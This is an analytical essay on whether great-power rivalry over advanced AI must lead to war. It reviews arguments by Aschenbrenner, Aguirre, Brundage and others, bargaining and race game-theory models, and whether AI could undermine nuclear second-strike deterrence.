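# Whether great-power competition over advanced AI must end in armed conflict

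## The claim that rivalry over advanced AI leads to war

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. Public figures were already linking competition over AI to great-power war in the late 2010s. The World Economic Forum (2018) recorded Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world and Elon Musk's remark that the race was the most likely cause of a third world war. Analysts have since developed a more careful argument about what a state would do if it saw a rival close to building machines far more capable than people.

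Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A state holds a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that no other state or coalition could constrain it.

Authors define AGI differently and disagree about when it will arrive. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves the full term for AI that does roughly all human intellectual work at expert level, without supervision. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds the capacity for self-improvement in his essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to absorb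 it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The timing matters to whether competition leads to war, because a slow arrival leaves governments time to adapt and bargain.

### Types of attack and types of war

A state makes a preventive attack when it expects its rival to be stronger later and prefers to fight now. That forecast may reach years ahead and may be wrong. A state makes a preemptive attack when it has warning of a strike and believes the strike is imminent.

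Writers on AI often blur preemptive and preventive war. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for military action to stop another state from acquiring AI that would pose an intolerable future threat, which is usually called preventive war. Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, and he defines it broadly to include missile strikes on data centers, cyberattacks, assassinations of researchers, and sabotage subtle enough to pass for a malfunction.

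Many of the ways a state could attack a rival's AI program fall well short of all-out war (a war between great powers with few limits on aims or weapons). For example, a government could corrupt a rival's training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, without killing anyone. Evidence that states would attack each other's AI programs is therefore weak evidence that they would fight an all-out war, unless there is also reason to expect escalation.

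### The argument in five premises

The case for war through preventive attack depends on five premises, though its proponents seldom list them separately:

1. Advanced AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Rivals will see that advantage coming while they can still act.
3. Rivals cannot trust the leader's promises about what it will do once it is stronger.
4. Rivals can stop the leader by force.
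5. Rivals will judge force cheaper than waiting.

If all five hold, somebody attacks. Whether the attack grows into all-out war then depends on how the victim responds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the boldest case for the first premise, that a lead in advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, says the essays draw on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks.

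Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI researchers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If so, a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq did in the 1991 Gulf War, and a few months might be enough if AI rapidly improved itself. He thinks the leading country would even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

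The Gulf War supports only part of this. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its equipment and trained with it. A country with a lead in research would still have to build equipment and train its forces to use it before the lead could help it win battles. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the RAND collection, rejects the premise outright for nuclear-armed states, arguing that a country without AGI could still keep the means to destroy an attacker's cities.

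The premise is harder to dismiss if it requires only that governments believe AGI is game-changing. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual effects. Aguirre likewise thinks this belief is enough. He doubts that any state could control superintelligence, so in his view a country might start a war to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have gained.

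Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to take notice as AI revenue soars and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. Aguirre's account of the path to war begins when it is already clear that some company is about to develop rapidly self-improving AI. Governments may never get so clear a signal, or may not believe it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They think preventive war would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at accelerating speed. By the time the signs alarm a would-be attacker, it may be too late to act.

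**Distrust.** The third premise rests on what scholars call a commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep a promise once it has grown stronger. Aschenbrenner applies similar reasoning to arms control. The nuclear reductions of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a state could gain that lead through a secret crash program, and he concludes that no agreement would be stable during the race.

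Aschenbrenner's own remedy is hard to reconcile with this. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. But Washington would then have the least need to keep its word. He assumes that China would have no alternative by that point, and he hopes the offer would prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But if China foresaw the offer and distrusted it, it would have reason to attack earlier.

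Mueller lists the possible targets of an attack on a rival's AI program: laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Aguirre assumes that major governments can destroy a rival's program. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because cyberattacks might not succeed and strikes on data centers in China or the United States would hit a nuclear-armed country. It is also easier to damage a program than to stop it for long, and a strike that delayed the leader by only a few months might leave the attacker facing the same rival and now at war with it.

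How much a lagging state loses by waiting depends on its other options, and one of them is theft. Aguirre expects that governments would rather obtain a rival's AI than destroy it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms. If he was right, Beijing could have kept up through espionage and lost far less than it would in a war, which weakens the case for a Chinese attack. Mueller raises the possibility that China might let American firms reach AGI first and count on using the technology more effectively.

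The danger of nuclear retaliation also gives governments a reason to avoid force. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage.

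Uncertainty also compounds along a chain of premises. As an illustration, if each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Someone could find every premise plausible and still think this route to war less likely than not.

### War as certain, likely or more likely than before

The claim that rivalry over advanced AI leads to war can mean that war is inevitable, that it is more likely than not, or that the rivalry raises the risk of war. Each version needs different evidence. The third is the most modest. If rivalry raised the chance of war from 1 percent to 3 percent, that would be very serious, but peace would still be far more likely.

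Aguirre comes closest to saying that war must come. Once a race begins, he argues, it can end in four ways:

- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
- One party wins and stops the others.
- The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He doubts that the race will halt peacefully, because no participant will stop while the others continue. He also doubts that one party could win without a fight, because its rivals would foresee their own disempowerment and try to seize or destroy its AI. Such attacks might begin with sabotage of training runs or chip plants. He thinks they would stop only when the parties could no longer race or no longer attack, which probably means a catastrophic war because each side would consider the stakes existential. If several parties reach superintelligence at about the same time, they either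 lose control of it or face each other as enemies with extremely powerful weapons. He concludes that the race ends either in catastrophic conflict or with humans losing control to AI.

Even here, Aguirre does not quite predict that war must come, since in one of the two endings AI takes control, possibly without a war between states. The conclusion also applies only while the race continues, and much of the essay is a plan for stopping it through international limits on computing power. Elsewhere Aguirre writes more loosely that "we may well end up in a world war" because of AGI. The weakest step in the argument is from sabotage to catastrophe, since two governments could trade limited, deniable attacks for years, each holding back for fear of how the other might respond.

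Aschenbrenner claims that rivalry over advanced AI raises the risk of war. With luck, he writes, there will be an all-out race with China, and "if we're unlucky, an all-out war." In *The Free World Must Prevail* he sees a "real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war, but he gives no probability. He is concerned partly because his forecast for AGI and some analysts' estimates of when China will be ready to invade Taiwan both fall around 2027. A war over Taiwan in that year could have causes that had little to do with AI. He also thinks the incentives to strike first will be tremendous, at least initially, but that a lead of about two years would give democracies time to stabilize the situation. He therefore treats war as a danger that American policy can reduce.

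Brundage calls an international crisis, or something worse, "likely the default outcome" of current approaches to AI, because competition rewards cutting corners and the technology is moving fast. His examples of a crisis are a flash war, a preventive war, a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, and a loss of human control over an AI system. Only the first two necessarily involve military action, and he gives neither a separate probability, so one can accept that some crisis is likely and still think war improbable. Brundage believes that shared safety standards, with verification and incentives to comply, could prevent the worst outcomes.

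### Other routes to war

Rejecting any one of the five premises defeats the claim that preventive war is inevitable, but it does not guarantee peace, because wars can start in ways that do not depend on those premises.

Brookings' short commentary *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* focuses on the danger that a state might attack because it feels strong. Aggressors often persuade themselves that a new technology or plan will bring a quick victory, as Germany did in 1914, the United States in Iraq in 2003 and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. A partial lead in AI could encourage the same mistake. These examples show that the mistake happens, but not how often, because the commentary does not count the cases in which a new weapon led no state to attack. Mueller adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its lead.

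War might also start through automation or error. In the flash war that Brundage describes, automated systems react to one another so quickly that they do great harm before anyone can intervene. Mueller presumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Brundage would reply that past leaders had at least some time to talk and think, which automation may take away. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might miscalculate by entering a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its forces. They also note that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, which is the preemptive danger in its strict sense. They think an AI race could tip an existing dispute into war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

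Different kinds of evidence bear on the five premises. Technical analysis of submarines, missile defenses and command systems can test whether AI would give one state a decisive advantage. Formal models of bargaining show when distrust of a stronger rival's promises leads to fighting and when a settlement is still possible. The history of strikes on nuclear programs and of earlier shifts in power gives some indication of how often fearful states attacked and what they achieved. Whether force could work without intolerable consequences is also the central question about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrent in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. Exercises and forecasts provide evidence of uneven quality about how decision-makers might judge the dangers of waiting. The conduct of the US and Chinese governments shows whether either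 already acts as though it expects its rival to gain a decisive lead.

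## What formal models say about war and racing

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep. If two governments could foresee how a war would probably end, they could agree to something close to that result and avoid the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them, and later political scientists built much of their formal work on his answers. One of those answers, the commitment problem, is the basis for the claim that a state might attack before its rival completes a powerful AI.

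In other models, two states each choose whether to rush AI development or hold back, and researchers use them to test whether restraint can last. A race can raise the danger of war, but several of these models give the players no way to attack each other, so a proof that racing is hard to avoid doesn't show that war is also hard to avoid.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share runs from 0, where B gets everything, to 1, where A gets everything. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, measured on the same scale as the prize.

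A expects p − a from fighting, so it prefers any larger share to war. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than war would. For example, if A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, each has 0.1 more than it would expect from war.

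If one state grows stronger, it can demand more, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to war, because fighting would harm them both. A large imbalance of power therefore does not explain war by itself.

The costs a and b also reflect how much each side values the prize. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs count as large even when neither expects much damage. By the same reasoning, if a government comes to believe that its whole future depends on who builds superintelligence first, the same expected destruction counts for less relative to the prize, and the bargaining range narrows.

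The model also assumes that leaders do not like gambling with their countries and that they can divide the issue in dispute. First place in a race to superintelligence may be impossible to share, but Fearon's general answer to such problems is that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or even draw lots. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that war over an indivisible prize is already a kind of lottery, and a destructive one, so both sides would do better with a peaceful lottery that gave them the same odds. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as another case of states being unable to bind themselves.

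### When the sides disagree about their strength

Suppose A still has an 80 percent chance of winning, but B thinks the chance is only 50 percent. B will concede at most 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. A will demand at least 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. No division satisfies both, so they may fight even though they could have settled if B had known the true odds.

The range closes when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the combined cost of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2 instead, A would accept 0.6 and B would concede up to 0.7, so the range would reopen. Two probability estimates cannot differ by more than 1, so optimism about winning cannot close the range once the combined cost exceeds 1, as it easily could in a nuclear war. Even then, a government might misjudge how far its opponent will go before backing down, which is a separate danger.

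A may not be able to correct B's mistake by telling it the truth. B knows that A would claim to be strong even if it were weak, because the claim might win A a better deal. Proving its strength can also weaken A. If A demonstrated a secret way into B's computer networks, B would close it.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Satellites can reveal tanks and data centers, but the algorithms a data center is running are much harder to identify from outside. The problem will get worse if companies keep their best models internal for longer. Delaney adds that a few well-placed spies in a rival's leading project would reduce the uncertainty, so espionage might make war less likely.

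However, two governments could share all their information and still disagree about how AI will affect military power. People with access to the same public facts already disagree widely about this. Leaders who are rational in Fearon's strict sense would reach the same estimate from the same facts, and he attributes any remaining disagreement to bias or to the difficulty of the problem.

Better information can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, whose leaders were unsure in 1938 how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that they could not satisfy him, which made war more likely. Delaney recommends greater transparency about AI but accepts that it could backfire in a similar way if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

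### When a stronger state would break its promise

Now suppose each side knows exactly how strong the other is, but A is close to a breakthrough. Today B has an even chance of winning a war. After the breakthrough, B would have no chance, and A could take everything with little loss. A might promise to leave B half, but nothing would force A to keep that promise, so B expects to end up with nothing if it waits.

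For B, fighting now is worth 0.5 minus the cost of war, and waiting is worth 0 because B expects to lose everything in dispute. If the cost is 0.1, war is worth 0.4 and B attacks. If the cost is a near-ruinous 0.9, war is worth −0.4 and B does better to wait. The two choices are equal at a cost of 0.5.

Much depends on how bad losing would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models states that put survival first and rank being at an adversary's mercy as low as human extinction. Such a state would consider nuclear ruin no worse than peaceful defeat, so it would take any gamble that offered some chance of staying independent, and the 0.9 in the example would no longer deter it. Governments do not always think this way. Japan's government, for example, surrendered in 1945 when it could have gone on fighting.

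B might also accept concessions in advance. Powell works out when A could offer enough to prevent an attack, which means as much as B could secure by fighting. A can give B everything the two sides have to divide in the present period. For later periods, A can credibly promise only what would be left after it took what its new strength could secure. If the present concessions and the credible future ones are together worth less to B than war, B attacks.

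In symbols, bargaining breaks down when

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

M_A(t) and M_B(t) are what A and B could secure by fighting at time t. V is the value of everything there is to divide between them, now and later, and δ is the weight they give the next period compared with this one. War comes when the growth in A's power over one period (the left side) exceeds the bargaining surplus (the right side), which is the amount the two sides save by not fighting.

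Powell also gives a simpler version for preventive war between patient states. If A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, B fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the example above, Δ is 0.5, so B attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of the prize. If war destroys a tenth of it, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.1, so B attacks. If war destroys nine tenths, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.9, so B does not attack. The threshold is lower than 0.5 because in Powell's version a war would still be costly for A after the breakthrough. A would therefore settle for slightly less than the whole prize, and B would still get something by waiting.

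Even the largest possible shift, from certain defeat for A to certain victory, meets the condition only if war would destroy less than half the prize. This is a strong reason to doubt that preventive war is inevitable between two states that can devastate each other, but only if B could still do that damage when it attacked and leaders thought the damage worse than submission.

The speed of the shift in power also matters. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by the same 0.5 in five steps of 0.1, with time to renegotiate between steps, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. At each step the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.1, so no step meets the condition. The model therefore points toward peace if armies need more than a few years to absorb AGI, as Mueller expects, and toward war if a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues.

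The model assumes that B can lock in its share by fighting, because the war settles who gets what. The inequality does not apply to sabotage that only delays A's program, because that leaves the division unsettled.

The same mechanism can produce preemptive attacks. Suppose A's chance of winning is p + f if it strikes first and p − f if B does. Striking first rather than second then raises either side's chance of winning by 2f. Powell shows that no stable settlement exists when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If that share is a tenth, the condition is met when each side has a 56 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 44 percent chance if it strikes second. AI that was much better at breaking into command systems than at defending them could create an advantage of that size.

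Concessions can also shift power. A state might once have hesitated to give up a mountain range that helped defend the rest of its territory. Similarly, a government that sold advanced chips to calm a rival would also be helping the rival's AI program. Powell finds that small concessions with small effects need not lead to war. War becomes a risk when a single concession abruptly changes the balance of power.

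He also describes a route to war that requires no sudden shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival but expect that doing so permanently would cost more than removing the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state about the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. A long contest in AI-enabled weapons could put leaders in the same position.

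### How likely must a decisive advantage be?

Delaney thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military partners, but other countries could not, by definition, impose such penalties on a state with a decisive advantage. Delaney concludes that rivals might have a rational case for preventive war as defined here, which he calls preemptive war, and that war over AI is more likely than he had previously believed.

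A commenter on the essay who had spent time on the same question put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent. He doubted that superintelligence would reliably destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, and he expected there to be defenses against drone swarms. Fearon, in a 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, also disputes that AGI would disarm a nuclear-armed state.

In the bargaining example, this disagreement can determine whether B attacks. Let q be B's estimate of the chance that superintelligence would give A a decisive advantage. B gets nothing if it does and keeps its even share if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 0.5(1 − q) to B, while fighting now is worth 0.5 − b, so B attacks only if the cost of war, b, is less than q/2. That limit is 0.25 if q is 50 percent and 0.05 if q is 10 percent. If war costs 0.1, B attacks on Delaney's estimate and waits on the commenter's.

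B's choice depends on its leaders' own estimate of q. The same commenter expected governments to doubt that superintelligence would give a rival a decisive advantage, and so to see it as nowhere near a reason for a strike. Another thought foreign governments would see superintelligence as a useful commercial product whose military uses would spread slowly, much as those of computers did.

Delaney emphasizes that a rival's superintelligence would not be intolerable in itself. If the rival could somehow guarantee that it would share the wealth and not abuse the technology, other countries would find that far more attractive than nuclear war. Two of the essay's remedies aim to make such a guarantee believable: better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. But an honest leader could still be replaced by a successor with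 other plans, and other countries would have to know that the rival could not retrain its AI after signing the treaty.

### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with a nuclear arms race. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1 point. If only one state builds them, it can take 2 points from the other. If both build them, neither takes anything. In each cell of the table, State 1's payoff comes first.

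| | State 2 holds back | State 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **State 1 builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets a payoff of 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If State 2 builds, State 1 gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. State 1 therefore builds whatever State 2 does, and the same is true of State 2. Both end up with −1, although each would get 0 if both held back. In this game, neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something punishes the state that breaks it.

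A trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, has different payoffs. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman use the numbers below for a race to superintelligence. (Their own table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the order here is reversed.)

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
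| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the trust dilemma, each state does best by matching the other's choice of restraint or racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both persist, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Economists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both states race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must change the payoffs, for instance through penalties, because each state would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying. In a trust dilemma, a state that is certain the other is complying has no reason to cheat, so inspections that provide that assurance may be enough.

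The payoffs determine how confident a state must be that the other will hold back before it should do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is about 11 percent. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a stag hunt with the same payoffs except that mutual cooperation is worth 3 instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. A trust dilemma can still end in a race even though both states would have preferred to stop.

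### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman begin by granting two assumptions to those who want the United States to race. The first state to develop superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

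- Rivals would see the American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it.
- A system able to overpower the world's armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The sudden progress that would produce such an advantage would also leave little time to develop controls.
- The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which could end American democracy.

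They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they doubt all of them. Its rivals could fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. Washington could hide its progress, which they think unlikely for a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff. Or China could be too confident of winning to see a reason to attack, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States time for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the research and would have more reason to use force if it could not.

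The least certain step in the argument is that a threatened rival would go to war. Katzke and Futerman recognize that all-out nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. They suggest that a state might still try a limited strike, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. The argument therefore supports the claim that war is a risk, and the size of that risk depends on how confident leaders are that they can control escalation.

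One of their examples shows why a frightened state might race even when it knows the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. The Chinese system would either escape control or leave China dominant. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will build. An inspection system that lowered the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would make restraint the safer choice.

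Their conclusion that the race is a trust dilemma depends on the payoffs they assign. They value mutual restraint at 10 and racing alone at only 2 because of the three dangers. A government that believed it could control superintelligence and deter an attack, or that wanted dominance as well as security, would put a higher value on racing alone. If that value exceeded 10, the government would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

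*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely disaster must be for building superintelligence alone to be worse than mutual restraint. In its model, neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds. A state that builds alone gains W if it keeps control, but if it loses control, both sides suffer a disaster of size D. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

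Crossing the threshold makes restraint possible, but just past it, only for a state that is almost certain the other will also hold back. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing to the other side's controlled superintelligence is as bad as winning is good, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Each state should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 44 percent chance that its rival will too.

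Readers of the post questioned the payoffs. One pointed out that someone who valued the distant future might put winning on the same scale as extinction, and thought a leader might be tempted by the chance that superintelligence would help them live far longer. The author replied that heads of government were probably not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

### Two RAND models

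Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not assume either kind of race. In their model, two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff F, and the other receives a smaller payoff S from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

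The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

If the shared cost c is larger than what a country gains by accelerating alone, the race becomes a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25 percent chance of being first, a country that accelerates alone gains 2 before the shared cost.

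| What one country gets | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the shared loss is 1, each country accelerates regardless of what its rival does, but if the loss is 3, each prefers to stay at the baseline as long as its rival does too.

A large enough fear of losing can turn this race back into a prisoner's dilemma. If coming second meant foreign domination and had a payoff of −30, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 2 to 10, well above a cost of 3. In the forum post's model, the fear of losing does not affect the threshold. The results differ because restraint in the forum post means that both sides stop and nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND model, the slower race still produces a winner, so a country that holds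 back has a 50 percent risk of coming second even if its rival does the same. An agreement to stop, if both sides could verify it, would therefore remove the fear of losing, while an agreement to slow down would not.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If each keeps to a fixed strategy, restraint is stable when

[g/(1 − g)] × [(0.5 − x)(F − S) − c] < C − H

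Here g is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, C is what a country earns in a round without AGI if both keep to the baseline, and H is what it earns if it accelerates alone. In the illustration with a shared cost of 1, steady development must earn a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating if the chance of arrival is 10 percent, and at least 1 more if it is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when both countries think AGI is close.

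Accelerating might well benefit a country more in the short run, since it could sell better products. Countries would then need the threat of punishment to hold back. In one strategy, called a grim trigger, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, in the meantime, both countries are better off holding back than both accelerating. Each country must also be able to detect cheating before the race is over.

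The RAND model does not include attacks. Its shared cost can include conflict between great powers, but that cost is an assumption of the model, not a result of anyone's decision to fight. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) includes hostile action. In its simplest version, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse.

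Repeated play also worsens the outcome in Root's analysis, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint. Repetition helps when a state that cheats can expect to be punished later, but it may do harm when an early gain makes a state harder to punish, as a lead in AI might. Root does find that cooperation is possible in the last version, which adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

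### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a country as one person. Fearon says he leaves domestic politics aside, although he considers it very important that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm. Powell includes a small model of how this can cause war. Suppose a ruling faction has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory. Whoever rules keeps nine tenths of what the country has. The country would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Giving the country any share between 0.63 and 0.73 of the prize would leave both countries better off than war. The faction, however, prefers war even if the enemy concedes everything, because it expects about 0.52 of the prize from fighting and only 0.5 from peace.

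Abraham and colleagues also leave out companies as independent players, assuming that governments set the pace and companies follow. A firm might race against its domestic competitors even if Washington and Beijing had agreed to slow down, and a government might not know how fast its own firms were moving. Other states matter too, including allies that could be drawn into a war and countries that might continue a race after the two leaders had stopped. Abraham and colleagues list adding these players among the necessary extensions to their model.

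The same model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. In practice, one might fear losing control of AI while the other mainly sees a chance to get ahead. The first would be in a trust dilemma and the second in a prisoner's dilemma, so the cautious government could not rely on the other to hold back. A government may also misread its rival's caution as weakness, or its rival's safety research as cover for a secret project.

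Even a complete model might not predict a particular war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines whether war breaks out in any one case. He compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

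## Whether advanced AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI gives a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it removes the rival's ability to retaliate. Better drones and a larger economy would not be enough if the rival could still destroy the leading state's cities. In his 2025 essay in the RAND collection on the AGI race, Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably leave that ability in place, because a threatened state has many ways to protect its weapons or find other ways to deliver them.

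### Why a second strike protects a weak state

A state has a secure second strike when its nuclear forces could survive an attack and then destroy the attacker's cities. In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could do great harm to the population behind it. Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons removed this step, so that a government that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities.

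North Korea is his main example. It has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. Today an invader would risk losing cities. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this does not remove that risk and has not let Washington force the Kim regime to give up its weapons. However, the example does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because Seoul lies within range of the North's conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and nobody invaded North Korea in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006.

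Nuclear deterrence does not rule out war. Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent. AGI could therefore help a state take territory that a nuclear-armed rival values less than its own survival. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such a war could start even if both countries' nuclear forces were secure, and it could then escalate.

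To escape retaliation altogether, an attacker would have to destroy or disable its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop nearly all of them afterward.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers survive by staying hidden. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute report, described major powers' growing ability to destroy moving targets, especially mobile missiles. AI might extend that ability by combining satellite images, radio intercepts and drone video quickly enough to follow launchers as they move. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), by the political scientist Horowitz, explains that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give warning of passing submarines.

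The larger worry is that AI will speed up the science of detection. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of where today's pace would take it by the end of that submarine's service life. One possible route is the discovery of superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. But the tenfold speedup is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate how much AI will accelerate science.

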